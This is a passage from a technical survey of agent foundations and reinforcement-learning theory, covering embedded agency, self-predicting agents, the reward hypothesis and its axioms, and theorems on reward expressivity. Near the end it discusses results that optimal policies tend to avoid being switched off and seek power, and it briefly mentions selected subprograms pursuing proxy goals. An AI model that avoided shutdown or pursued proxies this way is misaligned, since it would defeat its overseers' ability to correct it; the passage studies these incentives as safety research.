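Players in a game of matching pennies avoid the same circularity by choosing at random. With a reflective oracle, AIXI-like agents can include each other among their hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues report that some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, although nobody can tell when they have settled. Agents can therefore model their equals without contradiction, but this result doesn't provide a practical way to do it. Later work on infra-Bayesian agents tries to remove the realizability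 assumption altogether.

### Putting the agent into the world

A reflective oracle lets an agent reason about other agents as powerful as itself, but the agent's reasoning still takes place outside the world. AIXI can represent a kind of death, since a program that models its environment may stop printing observations, but none of its hypotheses allow a falling roof tile to damage its memory and change how it decides. Hutter imagined AIXI controlling a humanoid robot, noted that without a teacher it would run out of battery, and left open whether it would form a model of itself.

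Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) dropped the assumption that the agent is outside its environment. In their formulation, the environment computes the agent and can alter it. The quantity to maximise is the expected value of placing a program of limited length in the world, whose rules then determine what happens to the program. Whoever chooses the program, rather than the agent, therefore does the optimising.

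Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant collected the difficulties of this position in *Embedded Agency* (2019) under four headings.

*Decision theory* concerns what it means for an embedded agent to have options. An MDP lists the results of every action, including those the agent will never take. Suppose a program can read its own code and must choose between 5 dollars and 10. If it is going to take the 5, the sentence "if I take the 10, I get nothing" is true in ordinary logic, because its first half is false. A program that acts on what it can prove about itself may prove this sentence and therefore take the 5, which makes the sentence true.

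The problem of *embedded world-models* is that an agent's model of its environment has to fit inside that environment. A complete plan of a workshop, kept in a notebook in the workshop, would have to include the notebook and the plan itself. This problem doesn't arise in an MDP, because the table of transition probabilities takes up no room in the world it describes.

*Robust delegation* concerns agents that build their successors. An operator program might write a better program and hand the workshop over to it. The operator needs some reason to trust its successor but can't predict the successor's choices in detail, because if it could, it wouldn't need a successor. An MDP has a single policy from beginning to end. The successor's choices are already part of that policy if the successor counts as part of the agent, but if it counts as part of the environment, someone must already know the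 probabilities of its actions.

Finally, *subsystem alignment* deals with agents whose parts have different goals. If the operator searches thousands of small planning programs and keeps the one that forecasts the highest income, the search may select a program that is good at producing high forecasts rather than high income. A policy in an MDP has no parts that could work against each other.

### Agents that predict themselves

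Meulemans and colleagues deal mainly with the first two of these problems, decision theory and world-models. Their agent's hypotheses are *universes*, each of which generates the agent's actions as well as its observations. The agent works in a cycle:

1. It chooses the action with the highest expected return, given what its mixture of universes predicts after that action.
2. It updates its beliefs on the action, so that universes in which it was unlikely to act this way lose weight.
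3. It receives an observation and a reward and updates its beliefs on those too.

AIXI has no counterpart to the second step, whose effect is clearest in the *twin prisoner's dilemma*. In this game, an agent plays once against a copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0.

Suppose the agent isn't sure it faces a copy. It assigns probability 0.4 to a universe where both cooperate, 0.4 to one where both defect, and 0.2 to universes where each player tosses a fair coin. If it cooperates, the universe where both defect is ruled out, and the probability that the opponent cooperates rises to 0.9. Cooperating is then worth 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. If the agent defects, the opponent cooperates with probability 0.1, and defecting is worth 3 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.2, so the agent cooperates. With these payoffs, it does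 so whenever it assigns a probability above 0.5 to facing a copy.

A causal decision theorist would object that the agent's choice has no influence on the opponent, and that defecting raises the agent's payoff by 1 whatever the opponent does. Meulemans and colleagues side with *evidential* decision theory, which treats one's own action as evidence about the world. They favor it because it allows new ways to cooperate and fits current AI models, which predict actions and observations in one sequence. These reasons support studying such agents but don't settle the philosophical dispute.

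The link between similar agents can come from a prior that favours short programs, without being specified by hand. Describing two unrelated agents might take two programs of 1,000 bits each, while describing two copies of one agent takes little more than 1,000 bits in total. Such a prior therefore gives more weight to universes with similar agents, and Meulemans and colleagues prove that it always links the agent's policy to its environment to some degree.

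For the predictions to converge, the true universe must be among the hypotheses, and that universe now contains the agent and its prior. Meulemans and colleagues show how to achieve this with reflective oracles or with a new device, the *reflective universal inductor*. Its oracle answers whether the probability that the next bit is b is greater than p, under a single mixture of programs that can consult the same oracle. They prove that such an inductor exists. The inductor ignores programs that run for ever without printing anything, whereas a reflective oracle can assign their probability arbitrarily. But all agents that use the inductor must share one prior, and they can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

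The agent in the cycle above plans as though all its later choices will be optimal, so it ignores what it knows about its own weaknesses. A variant optimizes only its next action, and estimates the value of what follows by using the self-model to predict what it will actually do. An operator who plans this way and tends to make mistakes when tired could take those later mistakes into account when deciding what to do now.

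An agent that predicts itself can still hold dogmatic beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, in their general setting, any set of deterministic policies can be stable. Each agent can hold beliefs that fit everything it observes and make its policy look best, because it never deviates from that policy to test them.

### An agent made of cells

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) take a more physical approach in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. They start from a world and build the agent out of its material. Their example of a world is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. Despite this simple rule, patterns in the grid can carry out any computation.

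An agent in such a world is a finite group of cells, some serving as inputs, some as outputs and the rest as memory. Predicting a cell's colour one step ahead requires knowing its 8 neighbours, and two steps ahead, the surrounding 24 cells. The surrounding cells needed to predict a group of cells form its boundary, which grows with the number of steps. If the memory's boundary for some number of steps consists exactly of the input cells, the memory's future over those steps depends only on its present contents and the inputs. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the agent then faces a POMDP with infinitely many states. The hidden state is the whole grid, and the agent's policy uses its own memory.

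Embedding an agent in this way therefore leads back to the framework of the 1960s, except that the agent must always be smaller than its environment. An agent with 10 memory cells, for example, has 1,024 possible internal states, so under constant input it must start repeating itself within 1,024 steps. The result applies only if the rest of the world can affect the agent's memory solely through its inputs. A stray pattern that hits and scrambles the memory, the grid's equivalent of the roof tile, would violate that condition.

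Nothing in the grid is a reward, so Lewandowski and colleagues propose an objective that needs none, which they call *interactivity*. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x, and K(x | y) the length when the program can also read y. Then

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour).

Behaviour here means the agent's inputs and outputs over a fixed number of steps. An agent that always prints 0 scores about zero, because its future is simple. One that prints coin tosses also scores about zero, because its past doesn't help to predict its future. A high score requires a complicated future that the past helps to predict. The highest possible score grows with the agent's capacity.

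Lewandowski and colleagues suggest that interactivity measures a capability for continual adaptation, though they say this is speculative. But an agent that stores 1,000 random bits and prints them repeatedly scores about 1,000 without adapting to anything, because the string is hard to describe from scratch and easy to copy from its past output.

K can't be computed, so the version used in practice replaces it with prediction errors. The agent predicts its own future behaviour, and its score is the squared error of a frozen copy of its predictor minus that of a copy that keeps learning. This rules out the repeating agent once its predictor has learned the pattern. The theorem that an agent does worse if it stops learning also becomes partly true by definition, because without learning the two copies are identical and the score is zero.

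The experiments had no outside world. The agent observed only its own actions, each a list of 1,000 numbers, and adjusted its policy by looking 10 steps ahead. Policies built from ordinary nonlinear neural networks soon collapsed and produced actions with no predictable structure. The same kind of network without the nonlinear steps kept its score up, and its actions moved in slowly changing waves. Making these networks deeper raised the score a lot, while making them wider raised it slightly.

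The networks had at most four layers, but calculating the effect of learning over 10 steps is like training a 40-layer network. Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting instability may explain part of the difference. The experiments are therefore better evidence about which networks can keep learning under this objective than about agents embedded in a world.

### Where the agent ends

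Both formalisms still need someone to say which part of the world is the agent. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* argues that facts about a system can't settle this on their own. It takes four conditions for agency from the philosophical literature: a system must have a boundary, be the source of its actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to that goal. It argues that each condition depends on a choice the observer must make.

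The paper illustrates the boundary between agent and environment with an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. A stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. Similarly, if a learning program uses a neural network and a random-number generator, the agent might be the whole program or only the network's last few layers. Where the boundary is drawn can change which policy is best.

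Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables the observer includes in a causal model. Goals are also hard to identify from behaviour. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees behaves exactly like one whose goal is 20 degrees, and a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. An observer could call a fixed rule that runs good machines and repairs worn ones adaptive, because it responds to the machine's condition, or not adaptive, because the rule itself never changes.

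*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* makes a philosophical argument and offers no formal proof. Even if every description of an agent needs a frame, the choice of frame need not be arbitrary, since some frames predict a system's behaviour far better than others. Daniel Dennett, for example, holds that we should call something an agent when it is useful to do so. The paper mentions his view as a possible principle for choosing frames but does not settle on one.

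In the grid worlds of Lewandowski and colleagues, every finite group of cells has a boundary that, together with the group's present state, determines its next state. Both a blank patch and a working program have such a boundary, so the rule that updates the cells doesn't determine which cells make up the agent. Someone has to decide which cells count as the agent's memory, inputs and outputs.

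## Whether every goal can be written as a reward, from 2004

A grid of cells contains no rewards, so a designer who wants an agent in it to pursue a goal has to add them. Sutton's reward hypothesis, from 2004, implies that this is always possible. He proposed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be treated as maximising the expected sum of a "received scalar signal" (a single number).

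In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton made a bolder claim, about abilities rather than goals. *Reward is enough* proposes that every ability we associate with intelligence serves to maximise some reward. A squirrel's brain, for example, may be maximising something like satiation, and its skills at climbing and remembering would serve that end.

Either claim could be true without the other. Rewards might express every goal even if maximising them never produced language, and one simple reward might produce every ability in a rich enough world even if some human goals could not be written as rewards. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, link the two claims through the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of achieving goals. They point out that under this definition, if every goal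 can be written as a reward, reinforcement learning is sufficient for building intelligence.

### Is reward enough for intelligence?

One example in the 2021 paper is a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness. It would need to tell clean plates from dirty ones, remember where things go, predict mess from conversation and persuade children to make less of it. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, objects that the robot could also get rid of the plates, the pets and the family. Its designer would have to add constraints and recheck them whenever a child or pet joined the household. The robot can't learn by trial and error that it must not kill. The designer could write the constraints into the reward, but Glukhov argues that some of the intelligence would then come from the designer.

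The best reply is that this objection addresses a different question. The kitchen example shows that a simple reward can produce terrible behaviour, which doesn't rule out that it can also produce every ability. A robot that disposed of a family to keep the kitchen clean would have to perceive, plan and overcome resistance, so its intelligence would make it dangerous. Go programs provide a real example of one reward producing several abilities. Earlier programs treated shape recognition, local tactics and endgames as separate problems, while AlphaGo maximised its number of wins and developed all three.

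Glukhov's economic argument is more troublesome. He thinks a typical innovator's expected reward is negligible or slightly negative, yet people still innovate. An economist can add "calling" and "personal fulfilment" to the reward until the total is positive, but then it is hard to say what the innovator is maximising or how anyone would check.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) note in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that any deterministic policy that depends only on the state is optimal for a reward of +1 for the action it prescribes and −1 for any other. The claim that reward is enough is therefore informative only if the reward is simple and somebody states it before seeing the behaviour. Whether such rewards produce general intelligence is an empirical question that the theorems in this section don't settle.

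### Two lamps

If a goal is a single policy, the same construction proves the reward hypothesis in one line. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, therefore considered richer goals. They imagine a designer who has a task in mind and an agent that learns only from rewards. The task might be a set of acceptable policies. A reward expresses it if every acceptable policy has a higher value from the starting state than every unacceptable one. The reward has to be *Markov*, meaning that it depends only on the latest state, action and next state. They proved that some of these tasks have no Markov reward that expresses them.

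Their smallest interesting example has two states, and the task is to act differently in them. Suppose an operator alternates daily between two machines and sets the lamp on that day's machine to red or green. The owner wants the two lamps to have different colours but doesn't care which is which. The state is the machine the operator is visiting, and the colour doesn't affect where the operator goes next.

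Every policy then visits the machines equally often. With γ = 0.9 and a start at machine 1, the discounted number of visits is d₁ = 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26 for machine 1 and d₂ = 0.9 × 5.26 = 4.74 for machine 2. Let r₁ and r₂ be the rewards for each colour at the two machines. A policy that chooses colour a at machine 1 and colour b at machine 2 has the value

V(a, b) = d₁r₁(a) + d₂r₂(b).

Adding the values of the two acceptable policies gives

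V(red, green) + V(green, red) = d₁[r₁(red) + r₁(green)] + d₂[r₂(red) + r₂(green)] = V(red, red) + V(green, green).

If both acceptable policies were worth more than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. They are always equal, so no reward works. For example, rewards of 1 for red at machine 1 and green at machine 2 give the acceptable policies values of 10 and 0, and the unacceptable ones 5.26 and 4.74.

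Abel and colleagues show that changing the transition probabilities or the discount factor doesn't help, because policy improvement can turn any policy into an optimal one by changing the action in one state at a time, without ever lowering the value. So if a reward expresses a task, a chain of such changes must connect any two acceptable policies without leaving the acceptable set. Red–green and green–red differ at both machines, and changing the action at only one gives red–red or green–green, which are both unacceptable.

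Whether a reward can express a task can depend on how strictly Alice defines success. Suppose she accepts anything except green at both machines. A reward of 1 for every red lamp gives the acceptable policies values of 10, 5.26 and 4.74, all above the 0 for green–green. But if she wants the three acceptable policies to be equally good, then by the equation above, green–green must be just as good.

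If a reward can express a task, it is easy to find. A policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, so a computer can use linear programming to search for rewards that put each acceptable policy ahead of its unacceptable neighbours by the widest margin. If the widest margin is zero, no reward expresses the task. Abel and colleagues ran this test on random sets of policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting some of the sets were inexpressible, and that share rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also proved that a task may be expressible in each of several environments without any one reward expressing it in all of them, so Alice may need to know which environment Bob will be working in.

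*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives an exact condition for a related case, in which policies may choose actions at random and the acceptable policies must be exactly the optimal ones. A suitable reward exists if and only if the policies Alice accepts are exactly those that keep to a list of allowed actions for each state. A reward therefore cannot make "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, because all three moves would have to be on the list, and always playing rock would then be optimal too.

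### Giving the reward a memory

Adding the operator's colour from yesterday to the state solves the lamp problem. The owner can then pay 1 whenever today's colour is different. An operator who alternates colours while alternating machines gives the two lamps different, fixed colours. Both ways of doing this earn 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9, and any operator who ever repeats the previous day's colour earns less.

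The richer state makes the problem larger. There are now five states instead of two (the first day, and each machine with each of yesterday's colours) and 32 deterministic policies instead of four. A goal about an arbitrary pattern on eleven machines could require the operator to remember ten colours, which gives 1,024 combinations at every machine. Abel and colleagues left out rewards that depend on the whole history partly because of this growth. They also assume that Alice must use the states she is given. If Bob's sensors and memory don't record yesterday's colour, Bob can't use the richer state.

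*Reward machines* keep the extra memory small. A reward machine has a few internal states, moves between them when certain events occur, and gives rewards. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), a miner has to find equipment, then gold or platinum, and then reach a marketplace. The machine changes state at each stage and gives a reward of 1 for gold or 1.1 for platinum when the miner reaches the marketplace. If the learner's state includes the machine's, the reward is Markov again and ordinary algorithms work. But the machine's memory is finite. *Reward Machines* (2020) explains that it can distinguish histories only by patterns that regular expressions can describe, so it can't keep an unlimited count of visits to a state.

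Alice could also use several rewards instead of more memory. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proved that a list of rewards can characterise any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. For the lamps, one reward could count red settings and another green ones, and the owner could require a discounted total of at least 4.7 for each. Red–green and green–red meet both requirements, while the other two policies each fail one.

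### From preferences to numbers

Abel and colleagues judge policies in a given environment. Other researchers start from preferences over outcomes, before specifying any environment, and ask when rewards can represent those preferences. They build on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

Let A, B and C be *lotteries*, meaning probability distributions over histories. The lottery pA + (1 − p)C gives A with probability p and C otherwise. A ≽ B means that A is at least as good as B, and A ~ B means that they are equally good. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem has four axioms.

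| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A ≽ B or B ≽ A | Any two lotteries have a ranking, even if it is a tie |
| Transitivity | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C | Rankings don't run in circles |
| Independence | A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for 0 < p < 1 | Mixing the same third lottery into both sides doesn't change their ranking |
| Continuity | If A ≽ B ≽ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ~ B for some p from 0 to 1 | Some gamble between the better and the worse lottery is exactly as good as the middle one |

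The axioms hold if and only if there is a *utility function* u such that one lottery is better than another exactly when its expected utility is higher. Constructing u relies on continuity. If the best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst has a utility of 0, then an outcome exactly as good as a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst has a utility of 0.7. Only the zero point and unit of u are arbitrary.

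Bowling and colleagues note that these four axioms already make the reward hypothesis true in a trivial sense, because the reward for event t after history h can be the change in utility, u(h followed by t) − u(h). But computing this reward may require remembering the entire history. It is harder to say when a reward can depend on the latest event alone.

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, added three axioms. What a policy would do in situations that never arise makes no difference. A ranking of plans before an action agrees with the ranking just after it. And two policies that agree for long enough are almost equally good. From the seven axioms Pitis derived a Bellman equation,

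U(s, a) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × (expected utility from the next state on),

in which the discount Γ may vary with the state and action, and may even exceed 1 for a while if there is discounting in the long run.

The axioms don't imply a fixed discount factor. In Pitis's example, someone walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths, and can jump down a level but not climb up. Walking on the low path forever has a utility of 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50, and routes with jumps have their own utilities. With γ = 0.9, the rewards that fit the high path and the jumping routes give the low path a value of −30 and the middle path −20, which ranks the low path below the middle one even though its utility is higher. Every other fixed discount factor also reverses their order.

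The failure affects only suboptimal policies. If U\* is the utility of acting optimally, then for any γ below 1 the reward R(s, a) = U\*(s, a) − γ × (expected U\* of the next state) makes the right policy optimal and gives it the right value. An agent that could compute the optimal policy would need nothing more. But Pitis argues that general-purpose goals may be so complicated that no agent finds the best policy, and an agent comparing two suboptimal policies needs the reward to rank them correctly.

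Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reached the same kind of equation with a single extra axiom, *memorylessness*, which says that a shared past doesn't affect the ranking of possible futures. The utility of event t followed by history h is then r(t) + m(t)u(h), where the multiplier m(t) is positive, so utilities can be calculated from two numbers per event instead of being specified for every history. A stronger axiom, additivity, sets every multiplier to 1, which makes utility the plain sum of rewards. A still stronger axiom, for tasks where only the final result matters, makes the utility of a history the score of its last state minus the score of its first. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh think this last axiom suits chess and freestyle swimming, but not figure skating, where the judges assess the whole performance.

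Bowling and colleagues then looked for one axiom that would cover discounted, undiscounted and episodic problems. Write t·A for "event t happens, and then A". Their axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, requires a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1 for each event such that, for all A and B,

[1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·A) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] B ~ [1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·B) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] A.

In words, placing t before two futures multiplies the difference in their worth by γ(t). The theorem is that a preference satisfies the four earlier axioms and this one if and only if it follows the expected value of a utility with u(empty history) = 0 and

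u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

The main step of the proof is short. The first four axioms provide u, and shifting it makes the empty history worth 0. Define r(t) as the utility of t alone. Now use the fifth axiom with h as A and the empty history as B. Since the utility of a lottery is its expected utility,

[1/(1 + γ(t))] u(t·h) + 0 = [1/(1 + γ(t))] r(t) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] u(h),

and multiplying by 1 + γ(t) gives the result. A constant γ(t) below 1 gives ordinary discounting, a value of 1 gives plain sums, and a value of 0 ends an episode.

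If a designer's preferences obey the axioms, the designer can also recover the reward from them. The event t alone has utility r(t), and t twice in a row has utility (1 + γ(t))r(t), so comparing the two gives the discount γ(t) unless r(t) is zero. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that recovers rewards and discounts from such comparisons.

### Goals that break the axioms

According to the theorem, whether a goal can be written as a reward depends on whether it obeys five rules. Each rule excludes something a person might reasonably want, although this claim is weakest for transitivity.

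Completeness fails for values that have no common scale. Bowling and colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang's discussion of justice and mercy. Someone who can't rank a just sentence against a merciful one is not necessarily indifferent between them. If the two were equally good, a slight improvement to the merciful sentence would make it preferable, but often the person still can't rank them. A reward function must give each sentence a number, so it either ranks them or makes them equal.

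Bowling and colleagues hold that no coherent goal has cyclical preferences, but a committee can easily produce them. Suppose three managers compare options A, B and C for a taxi service by safety, speed and energy use, and prefer whichever option wins on two of the three. If the options rank A, C, B on safety; B, A, C on speed; and C, B, A on energy use, then the managers prefer A to C, C to B, and B to A. A designer who had to build a single taxi for them would need another rule for choosing among the options.

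Aversion to risk is harder to classify. Suppose a goal scores lotteries by the mean of the total reward minus three times its variance. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses whether to receive 0 or 1 more. The best plan is to choose the opposite of the first reward, because the total is then always 1 and the score is 1. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5, a variance of 0.25 and a score of 0.75. An agent whose state doesn't record the first reward can't follow the best plan. Bowling and colleagues trace the problem to the fifth axiom and solve it by adding the first reward to the state.

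That recovers the best plan but not the whole ranking, because the goal also violates independence. A certain total of 2 scores 2 and beats a certain total of 1, which scores 1. If each is mixed half and half with a certain total of 1, the order flips, because the first mixture scores 0.75 and the second still scores 1. Expected utility always obeys independence, so no reward can reproduce these preferences, however much of the history it depends on.

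Some risk-averse goals cannot be expressed by any reward, but others can, sometimes only with a richer state. If a total of x has utility 1 − 2⁻ˣ, a certain 1 is worth 0.5, while an even chance of 0 or 2 is worth only 0.375. This goal is risk-averse but satisfies all five axioms, and a Markov reward can express it. Receiving 1 is worth ½ and halves the worth of everything afterwards, so r(t) and γ(t) are both ½. With the utility √x, the first four axioms hold but the fifth fails, and the state has to include the running total.

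Limits on averages also conflict with independence. A taxi's owner may want to earn as much as possible while keeping average energy use at or below 1. A plan that earns 10 and uses 2 breaks the limit, so a plan that earns 3 and uses nothing is better. If the taxi stays parked half the time under either plan, the first plan earns 5 and uses 1, which is within the limit, while the second earns only 1.5, so the first is better. Problems with such limits are called *constrained MDPs*, and Bowling and colleagues show that they can also violate continuity.

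Continuity rules out absolute priorities. Let A be twenty deliveries without an injury, B ten deliveries without an injury, and C an injury to a pedestrian. For someone who won't risk an injury to make more deliveries, a certain A is better than B, but any gamble between A and C with a chance of C is worse than B. No probability makes the gamble exactly as good as B, so these preferences violate continuity.

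The fifth axiom conflicts with some attitudes to delay. Suppose a coin toss decides between a concert and a less attractive film, and one of them comes only after a day's wait. If γ(t) is 1 for the wait, the axiom requires indifference about which one is delayed, but most people would rather delay the film. A discount below 1 allows for this preference, as long as each day of waiting shrinks differences in value by the same factor. It can't accommodate someone who prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow but $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days. Adding a 100-day wait before both options reverses that person's ranking, but under the axiom a wait can only shrink the difference. The lamps are a similar case, because the better color is whichever one the previous lamp wasn't.

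Skalse and Abate, in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, prove that no scalar Markov reward can express certain multi-objective, risk-averse and "modal" tasks. Modal tasks concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. Skalse and Abate largely agree with Bowling and colleagues on the mathematics, but they differ over whether such tasks count against the hypothesis or fall outside a reasonable notion of a goal. The hypothesis is false as a claim about all goals, because people do ask for caution about variance and for some objectives to take absolute priority over others. It becomes a theorem when restricted to goals that satisfy the five axioms, and this version is useful because a designer can check a particular goal against them.

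### Absolute priorities

Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences that violate continuity but obey the other three axioms still have a utility, though it may be a list of numbers instead of one. These lists are compared *lexicographically*, like words in a dictionary, so a later entry matters only when all the earlier ones are equal.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extended this result to sequences of decisions and identified a simple case in which two entries are enough. Suppose one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe one, and that preferences among safe lotteries are continuous. The unsafe outcome then gets the utility (−1, 0) and a safe outcome gets (0, u), where u is an ordinary utility. The first entry of a lottery's expected utility is minus the probability of the unsafe outcome. If preferences are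 also memoryless, rewards accumulate as usual, except that each one counts in proportion to the chance that the unsafe outcome does not follow.

Suppose one delivery route carries a 5% risk of injury and allows 20 deliveries, while another carries a 4.9% risk and allows one. A lexicographic agent takes the second. An ordinary reward would lead to the same choice if the penalty for an injury exceeded the reward for 19,000 deliveries (19/0.001). In a known environment with finitely many policies to compare, some penalty is always large enough. But any fixed penalty is too small for some other pair of routes whose risks are closer together. Like the result about several environments, this limit applies to rewards that a designer has to write before knowing where the agent will work.

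Even without the continuity axiom, a finite discounted problem has a stationary deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting point. A constrained MDP may have no such policy, and its best policy may have to randomize between actions. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute the difference to the independence axiom, which lexicographic rewards satisfy and constraints violate.

The drawback is that the second entry may almost never matter. Two routes through a real city rarely carry exactly the same risk, so a strict agent would give up any number of deliveries for a reduction in risk too small to measure. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that strict priority suits only goals that allow no trade-off, which may be uncommon in practice. Earlier algorithms let the agent give up a little of the first objective to improve the second. This is closer to how people treat safety, but the first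 objective no longer has absolute priority.

### Rewards as a notation for preferences

These theorems treat a reward as a way of writing down something else. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) develops this idea using the distinction in linguistics between syntax, the form of an expression, and semantics, its meaning. It treats rewards as syntax and a preference over policies as their meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own, because doubling every reward in an MDP turns the 7 into a 14 and leaves all preferences unchanged.

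This makes it possible to ask when two different rewards mean the same thing. Abel and Ho give the example of a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and, for motivation, adds a daily reward for improving on the previous day's time. The runner can collect this reward endlessly by alternating slow days with fast ones. Adding an equal penalty for getting slower removes the incentive. A result from 1999 by Andrew Ng and colleagues gives the general rule, which is that extra rewards are sure to preserve the best behaviour only if they are differences between scores attached to states. The added rewards can still make learning faster, so two notations with the same meaning may differ a good deal in practical use. (Whether a trained system pursues the reward that its designers wrote is a separate question.)

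Combining goals is also different from combining behaviours. Abel and Ho describe a rat that takes two paths to a large cheese. One also leads to a small blue cheese, and the other to a small pink one. Averaging the two paths may lead the rat straight to the large cheese, missing both small ones. To collect all three, the rat has to combine the goals first and then plan.

Abel and Ho compare about a dozen ways of writing goals, including average rewards, constraints, lexicographic rewards, temporal logic and short programs that compute rewards. Most can express goals that Markov rewards can't, though some are harder to compute with. They observe that the field has usually started from rewards because rewards suit dynamic programming, and that accounts starting from preferences have mostly ignored how long a preference takes to describe. With 100 states and two actions, a complete ranking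 of the deterministic policies has about 10³⁰ entries, while a Markov reward that depends on state and action needs only 200 numbers, too few to express most of the possible rankings.

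## What optimality theorems say about trained agents, from 2019

Suppose a designer has found a reward that expresses a goal exactly and wants to know how a policy trained on it will behave before using it. In the workshop, the designer can compute the optimal policy and inspect it, but this is infeasible in larger problems. Since 2019, several theorems have established properties that optimal or very competent policies share, without anyone having to compute them. Applying the theorems to real systems also requires assuming that what holds for optimal policies holds for trained ones, and that assumption is much less secure than the theorems.

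### Keeping options open

Several writers on AI, including Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell, had argued that a highly intelligent agent would tend to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both help with almost any goal. Critics thought this argument attributed human motives to machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) restated the dispute as a question about MDPs.

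An agent must choose between two actions. One switches it off for good. The other takes it to a hall with two rooms, A and B, and it can stay forever in whichever room it enters. Each of the three final states (off, A and B) gives a fixed reward per day, and the agent maximises its long-run average reward, so only the final state matters. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these states.

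| Off | Room A | Room B | Best choice at the fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch off |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch off |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four cases out of six, and the particular numbers don't matter much. Whenever switching off is strictly best, swapping its reward with room A's makes staying on strictly best. So every distribution that favours switching off has a matching one that favours staying on, and the second room adds others. With 100 rooms and rewards that all differ, switching off would be best in one case out of 101.

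In the theorem, "most reward functions" means most of the ways to reassign any given reward function's rewards among the states. Turner and colleagues prove that if one set of long-run outcomes contains a relabelled copy of another, then, under a condition on how the sets overlap, policies that maximise average reward end up in the larger set at least as often as in the smaller. In the video game Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of long-run outcomes open. Most reward functions over the game's states therefore make it optimal to avoid the ghosts, even though few of them resemble the real score.

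The discount factor also matters. At γ = 0, the agent at the fork compares only the rewards of the two possible next states, off and the hall. If those rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, both choices are equally likely to be optimal.

Turner and colleagues also define the *power* of a state as the average, over a range of reward functions, of what an optimal agent could get from there:

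POWER(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V\*(s) − R(s)].

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in the state. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, being off has a power of ½ and the hall has a power of ⅔, which is the expected value of the larger of two draws. But the option with more power can be optimal for fewer rewards. In one of their examples, the first door leads towards three final states and the second towards two of the same three. The first has more power, ¾ against ⅔, yet the second is optimal for two-thirds of rewards because it is the shorter way to those two states.

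The theorem covers optimal policies in finite, fully observable MDPs. Its argument applies to other single states as well as shutdown, so an agent also tends not to stay forever in one particular spot on the floor. The counting also gives every reassignment of rewards equal weight, whereas designers choose rewards on purpose. Turner and colleagues accept this but suspect that rewards without the unwanted incentive may be hard to specify.

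The theorem also depends on rewards being assigned to states. Among rewards that give +1 for the actions a chosen policy prescribes and −1 for any other, exactly half favour switching off at the fork. The theorem is therefore informative about designers who reward outcomes, but much less so about those who reward each step.

### A model that others can read off the agent's choices

An agent trained by a model-free method for a single goal can be expected to know little about its environment. For example, with γ = 0.9, the policy "run a good machine and repair a worn one" is optimal for every wear probability below 8/9, so an operator's correct policy shows only that the probability is below this limit.

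By contrast, the choices of an agent that can pursue many goals approximately determine its environment's transition probabilities, as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models*. They assumed an MDP without rewards that has finitely many states, all visible, and at least two actions. The transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The workshop meets these conditions, since running the machine wears it out and repairing it restores it.

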